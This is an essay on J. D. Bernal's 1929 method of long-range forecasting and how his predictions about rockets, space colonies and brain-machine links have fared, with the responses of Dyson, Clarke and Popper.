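# The future of desire and the future of fate in J. D. Bernal's method of forecasting

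## What Bernal proposed in 1929

John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish crystallographer, a scientist who uses X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in solids. His first book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), is an essay of about sixty small pages on the far future of humanity. Bernal spends most of it forecasting colonies in space, bodies rebuilt as machines, and brains wired together. In the first chapter, he distinguishes the future people wish for from the future that will come, and sets out rules for forecasting the second.

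Bernal was 27 when the book came out. McCray, in *Worldly Devils*, quotes the headline "NO MORE SEX!", which London's *Daily Herald* aimed at him in February 1929. He was by then a rising scientist. Slingsby, Barnes and colleagues (2021), in *John Desmond Bernal*, describe his four years in W. H. Bragg's laboratory at the Royal Institution in London, where he determined the atomic structure of graphite, and his return to Cambridge in 1927 as a lecturer in structural crystallography. The novelist C. P. Snow, in the encyclopedia entry *Bernal, John Desmond*, remembered that between about 1928 and 1931 Bernal talked a great deal about metals and the prospect of making entirely new materials. Accounts of his politics at the time differ, which matters for understanding what he himself hoped for. Snow says Bernal was already a believing Marxist when he arrived at Cambridge as a student, while Rose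 and Rose (2017), in *Red Scientist*, say he wrote the book "before and while he was becoming a Marxist".

The London firm Kegan Paul published the book in To-Day and To-Morrow, a series of 110 short volumes that C. K. Ogden edited between 1923 and 1931. The series began by accident, according to *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History* (Saunders 2018). Ogden had invited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane to read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge debating society, and arranged for Kegan Paul to print it. Haldane's *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1924, in the American edition) did so well that Ogden asked his friends for companion volumes. These usually described the present state of a subject and then projected it fifty or a hundred years ahead. In his gloomy reply to Haldane, *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), Bertrand Russell wrote that he would have liked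 to agree with Haldane's attractive picture, but long experience of statesmen made him fear that dominant groups would use science to increase their own power. Russell had distinguished in passing between what he wanted and what he expected, and five years later Bernal made that distinction the first rule of a method.

### The two futures

Bernal begins, "There are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate," and adds that human reason has never learnt to separate them. The future of desire is the one people wish for. Bernal finds it in every religion and in the secular reformers of his day, who replaced the paradise of the soul with the Utopia of the species. He considers these reformers as unrealistic as the believers and less imaginative. The future of fate, which he also calls destiny, is whatever will happen to the whole universe, not just to humanity, whether or not anyone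 wants it.

To study fate scientifically, a person would have to put aside all preference for one future over another. Bernal doesn't think anyone can quite do this, and he calls the understanding that would result "unattainable". He hopes that in trying to reach it, people may find their desires and the course of events growing closer together. He does not explain how that would happen, but he considers the attempt worth making, if only from curiosity.

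Bernal counts three methods in science: observation, experiment and prediction. Nobody can observe or experiment on events that have not happened, so a science of the future has only prediction. Other sciences use prediction too, but as a small part of the work, and "verification follows closely on its heels". An astronomer who miscalculates an eclipse finds out on the day, but someone who forecasts the next thousand years will die before the error shows, with no result to correct a bad habit of thought. That is presumably why Bernal discusses the forecaster's own mind before he discusses the world.

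### Wishing and habit

Bernal warns of two errors. One is to imagine a future that makes up for everything the present and past have lacked. The future has always been a convenient place to put hopes because nobody can yet refute claims about it. Bernal calls desires "the most delusive guides" in scientific prediction, and he calls what they produce illusion.

The opposite error is to take the present for granted. People grow up in a particular society and come to treat its accidents as laws of nature. Bernal thinks this danger is as great as wishing and more insidious, because even someone trying hard to imagine a different world will carry parts of the present one into it without noticing. Until the last few centuries, he says, the habit was so strong that only mystics pictured a future that was not a continuation of the present.

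Of the two errors, wishing distorts forecasts of the near future most, because the forecaster still cares about the people and events in it. Few people care much how things stand in ten thousand years, and the main error there is habit. To imagine a time that distant, a forecaster has to discard one customary form after another, and sooner or later stops doing so. As evidence, Bernal notes that even the more enlightened prophets end in "some static Utopia", a society that no longer changes, although everything they know points to ever faster change.

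Bernal calls this division lucky. He doesn't say why, but a forecaster can use it to know which mistake to suspect. Someone predicting the next election should distrust their hopes, while someone predicting the year 5000 should distrust anything that looks familiar. People ordinarily make both mistakes when they think about the future. Bernal says they expect it to be like the present "but more pleasant", or more unpleasant, depending on their disposition. His mention of unpleasant expectations implies that dread distorts a forecast in the same way as hope.

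### Lyell's principle and the three guides

Bernal replaces that expectation with a rule from geology. The nineteenth-century geologist Charles Lyell had argued that the slow processes visible today, such as erosion and the laying down of sediment, are enough to explain how the rocks came to be as they are. Bernal applies Lyell's principle to the future, stating that the present state of things, together with the forces now at work in it, implicitly contains the future state.

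Bernal was not the first to apply geology's way of reasoning to the future. The Spectator (1902) reported a lecture by H. G. Wells at the Royal Institution, where Bernal later worked, in which Wells argued that science had opened up the deep past by inference and could explore the future in the same way. Inference about the future is less safe, because a geologist can examine the strata and a forecaster has no comparable evidence. But the principle does require a forecast to start from some condition or force that exists now.

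Bernal names three guides for reading the present in this way. The first is history, by which he means the history of everything, with human history a very small part. A forecaster can infer from how things have changed how they will change. But nobody has yet found the laws of history, so for now it is mostly a source of examples. The second guide is the physical sciences, which supply the material from which the future must be built and the manner of building it. Bernal allows, though, that physical law may turn out to be a tautology that human beings are too limited to recognize as one.

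The last guide is the knowledge of human desires, although Bernal warned against them a page earlier. He calls this a paradox. The future according to our desires is an illusion, yet those desires are already tending to be "the chief agent of change in the universe". People change the world by acting on their desires, but they rarely get what they wanted, so nobody can predict the outcome directly from the desire.

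Desire therefore enters the method in two ways. The forecaster's own preference is a source of error and should be kept out. What people in general want and will work for is a cause of future events, and a forecaster who left it out would miss the strongest one. Someone who longs for peace must not raise the odds of peace on that account, but must count the longing of millions of people for peace among the things that may bring it about. The distinction is easy to draw in principle but hard to maintain in practice, because the forecaster also has desires and knows other people's partly through their own. Bernal does not address this difficulty in the first chapter, though he ends the book by asking whether people will change their desires once they can foresee where their actions lead.

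### Chance, determinism and the death rate of a town

The future is enormously complicated, and each part depends on the others, but Bernal argues that this complexity is "not completely chaotic". He treats it as a mixture of determinism, where we can see relationships, and chance, where we cannot. Chance in this sense depends on what the observer knows, so the same event can be a matter of chance from one point of view and fully determined from another.

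Bernal divides the world into what he calls complexes, such as a nebula, a planet, a sea, an animal or a society. Each has parts that are also complexes. He claims only that people cannot do science without some simplification like this, not that nature itself is divided this way. Each complex develops by its own rules, which include the average effect of many smaller things interacting more or less at random.

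Bernal's example is a town's death rate, which depends on how much the town spends on sanitary measures. Each death has definite causes, but across the whole town the individual deaths look like accidents. Invented numbers show why the total is still predictable. Suppose 100,000 people each run a 1.2 per cent risk of dying in a year, independently of one another. Nobody can predict who will die, but in about nineteen years out of twenty the total will be within 70 of 1,200. If better drains cut the risk to 1 per cent, the expected total drops to 1,000, a change far too large to attribute to chance. A forecaster who knows how much the town spends on drains can therefore say something useful about its death rate without knowing anything about individual citizens.

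Bernal adds that anyone studying a lower complex can ignore the higher ones, because an atom of oxygen behaves the same way in a nebula, a rock or a human brain. Since the complex that interests him is the human mind, he assumes that the rest of the universe will go on obeying its physical, chemical and biological laws except where people interfere. He says that scientists know very little about those laws in any absolute sense. But they know so much more about them than about human behaviour that he treats the astronomical and geological future as fixed and attributes nearly all the uncertainty to what people will do.

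### How far ahead knowledge reaches

For human affairs, Bernal extends the forecast in steps, each less secure than the one before. He predicts the immediate future by following tendencies already visible. Further out, he asks how people will apply and develop the knowledge they now have. Bernal calls this much the "minimal basis for prediction", but he argues that present knowledge also implies further advances along the same lines. In 1929 researchers were beginning to learn from X-rays how the molecules in a fibre link together, so one could reasonably suppose that chemists would one day design fibres to order. Most of his book is about the applications of such expected knowledge and their secondary results.

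Bernal writes that it is "clearly impossible" to go further and include unimagined discoveries, meaning those of which present knowledge gives no hint. He sees "a considerable chance" that one such discovery will be important enough to change the whole course of development. The town's death rate is predictable because many deaths average out, but a single discovery that changes everything has no others to offset it. Bernal replies that to be deterred by this chance would be to give up prediction altogether. The philosopher Karl Popper later argued that the growth of knowledge does make it impossible to forecast the course of history.

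### One field at a time

Even without unimagined discoveries, timing is hard to predict. Bernal thinks a forecaster can tell fairly well what will develop within a single field, but not how fast. The fields also constantly affect each other. A delay in chemistry, for example, holds up medicine, and slow progress in medicine changes what people ask of chemists. Because these unknown rates affect one another, the combined result grows more uncertain the further ahead a forecaster looks.

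Bernal gets around this problem by projecting each field separately. The forecaster lets one field develop while holding all the others constant, repeats this for each field, and then combines the results. Bernal says openly that the procedure is arbitrary, since no field ever develops alone, but it turns one impossible question into several that a person can at least think about.

Results obtained separately may not fit together, so Bernal adds the rule that all the parts of a forecast for a given date must be compatible. No field can rely on something that another field has not yet produced. If a forecast has people controlling the processes of life by chemical means, it must also give them very advanced chemical technique and apparatus. Progress in one field may also make whole sections of another superfluous. Bernal's example is synthetic food. A forecaster looking only at chemistry would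 predict a large industry making it, but if physiologists had meanwhile learned to use blood directly as the motive power for animals, that industry would have no purpose. A forecast that included both developments would be inconsistent, even though each was a reasonable prediction by itself.

Because the prerequisites are known but the rates are not, these rules make it easier to work out the order of events than their dates. Bernal also concedes that nobody can apply the method in detail. If we could, he says, we should be able not only to predict the future exactly "but to make it the present". A complete description of a future technique would amount to having that technique already.

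Bernal keeps to three fields, which he matches to the three enemies of the soul in Christian tradition. The World is physical nature: heat and cold, winds, rivers, matter and energy. The Flesh is the living things closer to us: animals, plants and, above all, the human body in health and disease. The Devil is the mind's own desires and fears, its "imaginations and stupidities". He takes each field in turn and assumes that progress continues there while humanity otherwise stays as it is.

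Bernal's best argument for forecasting methodically is that people who don't do so still have a picture of the future, formed by wishing and habit. In making his own, he has tried to name the distortions, said which kind of event he is leaving out, and checked the parts against one another. In his last chapter he gives his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance, and says he must justify the figure by "analysis of causes acting in the present". This is Lyell's principle again. It allowed sceptical readers in 1929 to start examining the forecast immediately, by asking whether the causes Bernal named existed and whether they pushed in the direction he said.

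## How the method worked in practice and how its predictions fared

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, Bernal begins with physical nature because he thinks prediction is most reliable there, and at first "almost a business of mathematics". He says industry still depended on nineteenth-century discoveries, which had replaced muscle with steam and electricity. It had hardly begun to use quantum theory, the new physics of the atom. He expects quantum theory to lead first to materials that chemists design molecule by molecule. The Oslo geochemist V. M. Goldschmidt was already making harder or softer substances by reproducing known structures with different atoms, and manufacturers already sold carboloy, a material hard enough to machine glass. Bernal expects similar work to extend to fibres and rubber, and eventually to substances that improve on living tissue. He thinks this would end the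 age of metals, with its mines and furnaces, in a "not so very distant" future.

He also expects engineers to transmit power efficiently by radio and to use sunlight directly, and chemists to make food with any flavour or texture people want. Everyone could then be rich and secure, but they would still have only one planet. Bernal notes that even if people used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would waste all but one two-billionth of the sun's output. That figure is about right, since the Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion. He expects necessity to strengthen an ambition to leave the Earth that already existed in 1929, and he thinks all the difficulty lies in leaving the Earth's surface.

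### Rockets and Maxwell's demon

A large rocket, Bernal says, needs a mass of gas "of the same order as the weight of the rocket itself", and he finds it hard to imagine how it could carry enough. The rocket equation, which Shortt (2017), in *Learn the rocket equation, part 1*, derives from the conservation of momentum, gives the amount. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and it has to accelerate all the propellant it has not yet burned, so the requirement grows exponentially:

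launch mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres per second, slightly faster than the 4.4 that Shortt gives for real hydrogen engines, the ratio of its mass at launch to its mass after the burn is about 12. Eleven of every twelve kilograms on the launch pad must therefore be propellant, even before allowing for air resistance and gravity during the climb.

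Whether Bernal was right depends on what he meant by the rocket. If he meant the empty vehicle, he was wrong by a factor of eleven, because gas equal to its empty weight would accelerate it to only 3.1 kilometres per second. If he meant the loaded vehicle, his statement is true but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. He expected radio-transmitted energy to remove half the difficulty, but engineers instead built rockets that are mostly propellant. According to the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, a rocket ready to launch into orbit is 85 to 90 per cent propellant and less than 2 per cent payload.

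Bernal's prediction about exhaust speed was further off. He wrote that in every rocket up to then, the hot gas molecules moved at random, and only their average motion in one direction did any work. He wanted "a form of Maxwell's Demon", a reference to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary creature that guards a tiny door, letting some molecules through and keeping others back. Bernal's demon would release only fast molecules heading away from the direction of travel.

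A de Laval nozzle, a tube that narrows and then widens, does this without sorting anything. The gas speeds up as the tube narrows and reaches the speed of sound at the narrowest point. Beyond that point it moves faster than sound, and gas at such speeds accelerates as the tube widens. According to Andøya Space's *Nozzle*, the molecules enter at high speeds in random directions and leave moving in largely the same direction.

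Robert Goddard, an American physicist, had tested such nozzles on rockets ten years before Bernal's book. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, Goddard (1919) found that ordinary rockets turned about 2 per cent of the powder's heat energy into motion of the exhaust gas, which left at about 1,000 feet per second. Steel chambers with smooth tapered nozzles raised the efficiency to over 64 per cent and the exhaust speed to just under 8,000 feet per second. Goddard calculated that, with an effective exhaust speed of 7,000 feet per second, a rocket would have to weigh 602 pounds at launch for one pound to escape the Earth's gravity. At half that speed, it would have to weigh 351,000 pounds, even if launched from an altitude of 15,000 feet.

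All of this was public. The major American newspapers all quoted the press release on Goddard's treatise, according to Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor*. In March 1926 he flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket. It reached 12.5 metres, according to Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*.

Bernal also put some hope in Professor Japolsky's "magnetofugal waves", vortex rings of magnetism that were supposed to travel through space without spreading out. He suggests that they may already have solved both space travel and wireless power, but they had solved neither. Japolsky (1947), in *Relative Directions of the Electric and Magnetic Vectors in Electromagnetic Waves*, was still asking in *Nature* whether the two fields in an electromagnetic wave are always at right angles, and no spacecraft has ever been propelled by his rings. Under Lyell's principle, a forecaster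 starts from the forces now at work. Bernal had missed a device that worked and put hope in Japolsky's waves, so he had two of those forces wrong before he predicted anything.

### The ten-mile globe

Bernal expected that once vessels could leave the Earth, their crews would want bases in space that spared them the dangerous landing. Navigators would live there first, then scientists, then anyone dissatisfied with conditions on Earth. He describes one such base in detail, a hollow globe ten miles across, built mostly from asteroids. Sunlight would pass through a hard transparent skin to a layer of fluid that works like chlorophyll. Beneath that would lie stores of solid oxygen, ice and carbon, then the machinery for air, climate and waste, and finally an open, weightless centre where twenty or thirty thousand people would get about on short wings. The design is still named after him. According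 to Darling's *Bernal sphere*, the physicist Gerard O'Neill based a colony on it almost half a century later, although O'Neill's was only 500 metres across and rotated twice a minute to give its inhabitants weight.

Bernal claims that an interior eight miles across would hold as much usable space as a countryside "one hundred and fifty miles square", allowing fifty feet of air above the ground. A sphere of that size has a volume of about 268 cubic miles, which would give about 28,300 square miles of floor if divided into levels fifty feet high. A square with sides of 150 miles has an area of 22,500 square miles, so his figure is about a fifth too low. On either figure, each inhabitant would have roughly a square mile.

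Bernal had more trouble with the inhabitants. Life among so few people, with no landscape or history, might be extremely dull, and he concedes that this criticism is valid if human beings have not changed. But his own starting assumption is that they have not. To make globe life plausible, he writes, "we must anticipate the later chapters" and suppose that people's interests have altered. He offers some evidence from 1929, such as scientists who care more about their colleagues than their neighbours, and art that no longer needs untouched nature for inspiration. But by supposing this change, he gave up field-by-field projection in the first field he tried. If he had kept to it, he would have reached the less exciting but useful result that people might be able to build the globes but not want to live in them.

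### The body as a fable

Bernal is more cautious from the start about the Flesh. He says surgery and biochemistry are too young for anyone to predict exactly how people will change the body, so the reader should take his account "rather as a fable".

Bernal does argue for the general direction. He thinks healthy living and selective breeding would only bring out what the species can already be. Altering the hereditary material, Haldane's favourite method, would be slow and eventually limited by what flesh and blood can do, so he turns to surgery. People have been adding to their bodies from outside since the first stone tool, and later with clothes and spectacles, so Bernal thinks the decisive step will be to put the foreign object inside living tissue. He sees little reason to keep the rest of the body. He calls a civilized worker's limbs "mere parasites" that use up nine-tenths of the energy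 in the worker's food.

In the fable, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and gives up his body to stay alive. Surgeons put his brain in a short, rigid cylinder, where a machine supplies it with blood. They connect his eyes to telescopes and microscopes, and his motor nerves to a set of limbs like a crustacean's, some delicate and some powerful. If the arrangement proves tolerable, people normally adopt it after an ordinary life of sixty to a hundred and twenty years, and it adds perhaps three hundred or a thousand more. Bernal then argues that anyone who can wire a nerve to an electrical device can also wire it to another person's brain, by radio if necessary. Minds joined like this would share memories and feelings, and a group that replaced its members as they died could go on indefinitely.

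Bernal's evidence gets weaker at every step. For the isolated brain, he cites an experiment on a dog, which he considers "three-quarters of the way" to doing the same with a human being. Nearly a century later, nobody has done so. For the shared mind, his only evidence is that nerve impulses are electrical.

Bernal combines the fields in his fifth chapter, where the globe, the best-known design in the book, becomes a stopgap, as does his synthetic-food industry. People who had shed most of their bodies would need little oxygen and no moist food, so, Bernal writes, the globes' division into cells "would cease to be necessary". He missed a similar conflict between his second and third chapters. In the second, scientists move into space because they can observe better there, but in the third, remote sense organs largely replace travel. An astronomer with remote senses could stay on Earth, as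 astronomers who use the Hubble Space Telescope do.

### The record so far

Bernal gave almost no dates, so a prediction that has not come true may only be late. His most exact success was on a minor point. He wrote that the first space travellers would probably explore without landing anywhere, and that if they returned at all, they would have to abandon their machine and come down by parachute. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth in Vostok 1, ejected and, according to NASA, landed by parachute. Bernal's prediction was more an informed guess than a prophecy, since Goddard had already proposed parachutes for bringing instruments back. It also did not fit the early American astronauts, who stayed inside their capsules.

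Bernal's predictions about sunlight have also fared well. Solar cells now turn it directly into electricity on a huge scale, and solar sails have flown, though they were far smaller than the ones he imagined. He described metal wings "acres in extent" that would carry a vessel as far as Neptune's orbit. Japan's IKAROS, which sailed between planets in 2010, had a sail of about 200 square metres, or a twentieth of an acre. Bernal also proposed propulsion by "positive rays at high potential", which engineers now call an ion engine. NASA's Dawn probe used one to tour the asteroid belt, but ion engines push far too weakly to lift anything off the ground, which is what he wanted them to do.

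In his chapter on the Devil, Bernal predicts planned research "employing hundreds of workers for many years". He underestimated the number of workers. In 2015 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper that listed more than 5,000 authors.

One part of the fable has also begun to come true. Bernal thought that delicate surgery could permanently connect nerves to apparatus, and that people would then direct machines "by pure volition". In March 2026 China's regulator approved an implant called NEO for commercial sale, and surgeons in Shanghai fitted the first one that July. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes how electrodes resting on the brain's protective outer layer pick up electrical activity when the patient thinks about moving a hand, and the system turns it into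 commands for a robotic glove. The first commercial patient can pick up objects and pour water, but would like finer control of his fingers. By 5 December, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026), surgeons had carried out 14 commercial implantations, and about 120 people in China had lived with some kind of brain implant for more than a month. More than thirty people have taken part in the work of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has permission for a pivotal trial in the United States, but not yet to sell the device.

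All these patients are trying to get back something they lost to injury or disease. Bernal expected people to give up working bodies for better ones, and nobody is doing that. Nor has anyone built one of his globes, sent a colony to another star, kept a human brain alive in a cylinder or merged two minds. Farms still grow nearly all the world's food. Wireless power can charge a phone on a pad but can't supply a town.

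Bernal's forecast that the age of metals would end failed more plainly. He said the end was "not so very distant", the nearest he came to giving a date, but the world now makes more than ten times as much steel as it did in 1929. He was right about the cause he proposed, since chemists did learn to design materials, beginning with nylon in the 1930s, but he left out that metallurgists would keep improving metals. Two other forecasts have the same omission. He predicted synthetic food, but farmers raised their yields several times over, and he predicted that rockets would need power from the ground, but engineers made chemical rockets good enough. In each case he assumed that the new technique would develop while its older rival stayed as it was in 1929. That mistake is easy to make with a method that changes one thing at a time, and Bernal made it in the field where he thought prediction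 was most certain.

### Bernal's own review in 1968

In November 1968 Bernal wrote a foreword for a new edition of the book. He noted that space travel by rocket was now a reality and that energy supplies had grown far beyond his predictions. He then listed later developments: nuclear fission, with the bomb and atomic power; nuclear fusion, with its "still-distant prospect" of unlimited power; the laser; the electronic computer; and the double helix of DNA, which he considered the greatest discovery in all modern science.

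Bernal deliberately left out unimagined discoveries, so by his own rules their absence was not a mistake, but two of them affect judgements he did make. He expected the return to Earth to be very difficult because it required precise control of acceleration, but by NASA's account a computer controlled Vostok's re-entry. He also preferred surgery to altering heredity, partly because the hereditary material was "a very inaccessible unit". After the discovery of the double helix, biologists learned to read and then edit that material, which made the case for starting with surgery much weaker.

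Forty years later, Bernal thought the weakest part of the book was the "synthetic chapters" at the end, which were meant to combine his projections for the separate fields into a forecast of something that could happen. He said these chapters needed the most alteration and "real predictive power". He suggested only that the study of animal behaviour should help, and said he could not tell where it might lead.

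### "About an even chance"

In one of those chapters, Bernal gives the book's only probability, writing that the scheme as a whole, "or something like it, has about an even chance of occurring". He then discusses what might drive people towards it or hold them back, but he never shows how these considerations lead to that estimate.

Forecasters commonly grade a probability with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25 either way. A weather forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on hundreds of days can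 still check whether it rains on about half of them, but this check isn't possible for Bernal, who gave a 50 per cent chance only once.

Bernal's estimate was still informative in 1929, when most readers would have put the chance near zero. A sceptic who gave the scheme a 1 per cent chance would score 0.98 if it came about, far worse than Bernal, and almost exactly 0 if it did not. The two estimates could in principle be compared this way, but only once the question was closed. Nobody can close it without a date, because the scheme could still come about as long as there are people.

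An even chance is also a bolder claim than it sounds, because Bernal would have to be fairly confident of every step in the scheme, including those he had told as a fable. As an illustration that is not Bernal's, the scheme might need three independent steps: people settle in space, mechanize their bodies, and link their minds. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, all three together have 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

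The steps may not be independent, though, since Bernal considers life in space and mechanized bodies "obviously complementary", and success with one would make the other likelier. The words "or something like it" also make his forecast more likely to come true. If five versions of the future each had a 10 per cent chance, and no two could both happen, the chance of getting one of them would also be a half. But he never says how close the likeness has to be. If a few thousand people with brain implants were living in orbit a century from now, his admirers and critics could disagree about whether the forecast was correct, and nothing in the book would settle the argument.

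## Whether forecasts can reach past discoveries not yet made

Bernal's two best-known admirers, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, also made long-range forecasts. Dyson gave the third Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College, London, in May 1972, eight months after Bernal died, and named it after Bernal's book, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He said that "astonishingly little" of the book had turned out to be wrong or irrelevant. He told the audience that he wouldn't criticize it in detail, and he mostly used it as a starting point for his own ideas.

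### Dyson's fifty years

Dyson thought the Moon landings made little difference to the plausibility of Bernal's forecast, because Bernal had predicted cheap emigration by large numbers of people, which the Apollo rockets could not provide. Dyson compared these rockets to the R101, a huge and fragile British airship of about 1930, and expected their successors to differ from them as much as a Boeing 747 differs from an airship. From this analogy he forecast space transport "at a reasonable price within about fifty years". He admitted that his grounds were essentially no firmer than Bernal's had been in 1929.

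Dyson said that taking a person into space need not, in principle, use more energy than taking one from New York to London, and a rough calculation supports him. Reaching escape speed takes about 63 million joules per kilogram, or 4.7 billion for a person weighing 75 kilograms. That is the energy in about 110 kilograms of jet fuel, close to one passenger's share of the fuel on a transatlantic flight. But the calculation leaves out the vehicle, which accounts for nearly all the cost. Dyson said that engineers would first have to make great advances in hypersonic aircraft, and traffic would have to grow enough to bring prices down.

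The fifty years ended in 2022. By then engineers had learned to land and reuse rocket boosters, which made satellites much cheaper to launch, but only governments and very rich people could afford a seat to orbit. That is still true in 2026. No hypersonic aircraft carries passengers, and fewer than a thousand people have ever been in orbit. Dyson was right about the energy, but he got the date wrong, and not because of an unexpected discovery. His mistake illustrates the problem Bernal described, that a forecaster can tell what will develop in a field better than how fast it will develop.

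### What molecular biology changed

Dyson said the decisive change since 1929 was the arrival of molecular biology, which let him see further than Bernal. He expected biologists to design microbes that refine oil, and later to release organisms that mine and clean up, such as oysters that extract gold from seawater and turn it into pearls. Eventually biologists would grow trees on comets. A comet has water, carbon and nitrogen but lacks warmth and air, so the trees would need leaves whose skin lets in visible light, blocks ultraviolet and loses very little heat. The trees would send their oxygen down to the roots, where people would live. On a comet ten miles across, gravity is so weak that ordinary wood could support a tree hundreds of miles tall. Nearer the sun, self-reproducing machines would build the floating cities Bernal had imagined. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that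 such machines were possible in theory.

The double helix was an unimagined discovery by Bernal's definition, so Dyson's lecture gives some idea of how such a discovery affects a forecast. Dyson changed his mind about how people would live in space but still expected them to live there. That is encouraging for Bernal, who had worried that a single discovery might divert the whole course of development. But Dyson had set out to honour Bernal's book, and someone who began with molecular biology and had never read it might not have thought of sending anyone to a comet. Dyson's version of the forecast has not been tested either. When Michael McNeil republished the lecture online in 2002, he judged its technologies almost as unrealized as in Bernal's day, although he was confident that they would come.

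Dyson is less reliable on what Bernal thought of his own book. He says Bernal admitted in the 1968 foreword that the chapter on the Devil was the book's least satisfactory part. But Bernal wrote there that this section "remains the most important", though he regretted having written it so much in Freudian terms. Bernal was more critical of the chapters that combine the three fields, where the method has to produce a forecast, and Dyson never asks whether it did.

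Dyson disagrees with Bernal about how to overcome the Devil, or human folly. He says Bernal hoped to defeat it with socialist organization and applied psychology. Dyson puts more trust in qualities such as courage, common sense and good humour, which he thinks have not changed since the Pilgrims sailed to Massachusetts in 1620. He quotes their governor, William Bradford, on the quarrels, shortage of money and fear of disaster that nearly stopped the voyage, and expects space settlers to face all three. His argument is about how people should meet the future and does not challenge Bernal's method of forecasting.

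### Clarke's praise

Clarke admired the book for decades. In the 1963 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, he called it "an extraordinary book of scientific predictions" and thought Bernal was probably the first to suggest that people might combine with machines (quoted in Fehlinger, *Re: JD Bernal*, 2001). In *Galactic gadgetry* (1995), a review for *Times Higher Education*, he called it the "most remarkable and far-seeing" volume in the To-Day and To-Morrow series.

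Some of the other books in the series forecast badly. Clarke lists predictions that flying boats with twenty engines would cross the oceans at 100 miles per hour, that films would stay silent, and that atomic energy would prove impossible. With 110 volumes by different authors, one was bound to look the most far-seeing seventy years later, even if they had all been guessing. Bernal's lead over the others is some evidence that he forecast well, but it would be stronger evidence if Clarke had picked him out in 1929.

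Clarke also remarks that history soon overtakes all futurology "not wisely placed a few thousand years ahead". He is joking, but the advice does work, only because nobody can yet check a prediction for the year 5000. Some of Bernal's good reputation has a similar basis, since he gave so few dates that his forecasts are hard to prove wrong.

Two years later, in *Mind stretch* (1997), Clarke wrote that Bernal and Haldane had "the gift of foresight". He contrasted them with N. S. Norway, an aircraft engineer better known as the novelist Nevil Shute. In 1929, the year of Bernal's book, Norway predicted that commercial aeroplanes would reach the limit of their development by about 1980, with a speed of 110 to 130 miles per hour and a total weight of 20 tons. By 1980 airliners flew more than four times as fast, and the largest weighed over 300 tons. Norway knew far more about aeroplanes than Bernal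 knew about rockets, so expertise was evidently not enough. But in the same review Clarke suspected that people might soon draw power from the energy of empty space, and thought this might explain some reports of cold fusion. Nearly thirty years later, no such power source exists.

A gift also differs from a method, which other people can learn and check. Clarke and Dyson both judge Bernal's visions, but neither asks whether he reached them by projecting one field at a time, or whether he would have done as well without his rules.

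Clarke did reject one of those rules, though he wasn't writing about Bernal. In a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reproduces at length, he agrees that nobody can anticipate breakthroughs. But he says a forecaster who leaves them out cannot give a valid picture of the future, because they have so often removed obstacles that looked insuperable. Most of his examples are of people who called something impossible. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never know the chemical composition of the stars, and within half a century of his death astronomers were working it out with the spectroscope. The physicist Ernest Rutherford often made fun of the idea of harnessing atomic energy, and five years after he died a team in Chicago started the first chain reaction. Before Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 made it possible, nobody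 had suggested that doctors might see inside a living body.

All these discoveries made more things possible, which is the reason for Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. Bernal mostly said that things were possible, which is the safer claim. But Clarke offers no way to include breakthroughs in a forecast, beyond keeping an open mind and imagining how today's machines would have looked to a scientist in 1900. He holds that a forecast without breakthroughs can't be valid and that nobody can foresee them. If he is right on both points, no long-range forecast is valid.

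### Popper's argument

Karl Popper drew that conclusion deliberately. His target was historicism, by which he meant any theory that claims to find laws or patterns in history and to predict its course from them. He had Marx particularly in mind. *Can we predict the future course of history?* summarizes his preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he says that the main text, whose arguments went back to 1935, had only shown historicism to be a poor method. He had since found a refutation, which has five steps:

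1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of human history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can be a basis for prediction in the way that theoretical physics is.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

Popper thought the second step was convincing by itself, because someone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Anyone in 1957 who understood clearly enough how the internet works would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a proof. He published a formal one in 1982, arguing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

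*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough 2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from what people knew about farming in his day and could not know how much they would learn later. Bernal made a similar mistake about metals by leaving out what metallurgists would learn.

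Bernal would have accepted Popper's second step. He wrote in 1929 that if we could apply his method in detail, we could make the future present, which is nearly the same idea. He also agreed that new knowledge changes history, since his book is about how it might. But he wrote as if historians would one day find laws of history, and Popper argues in his fourth step that they never will. This disagreement does little to weaken Bernal's forecast, because he did not use any such laws in it.

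Popper said that his argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that it allows conditional predictions. An economist can still predict what a tax cut will do over the next year if nothing else changes much. This limit helps Bernal less, because new knowledge influences nearly everything he forecasts. The argument allows his projections for single fields, which are conditional, but not his unconditional claim that the scheme as a whole has an even chance.

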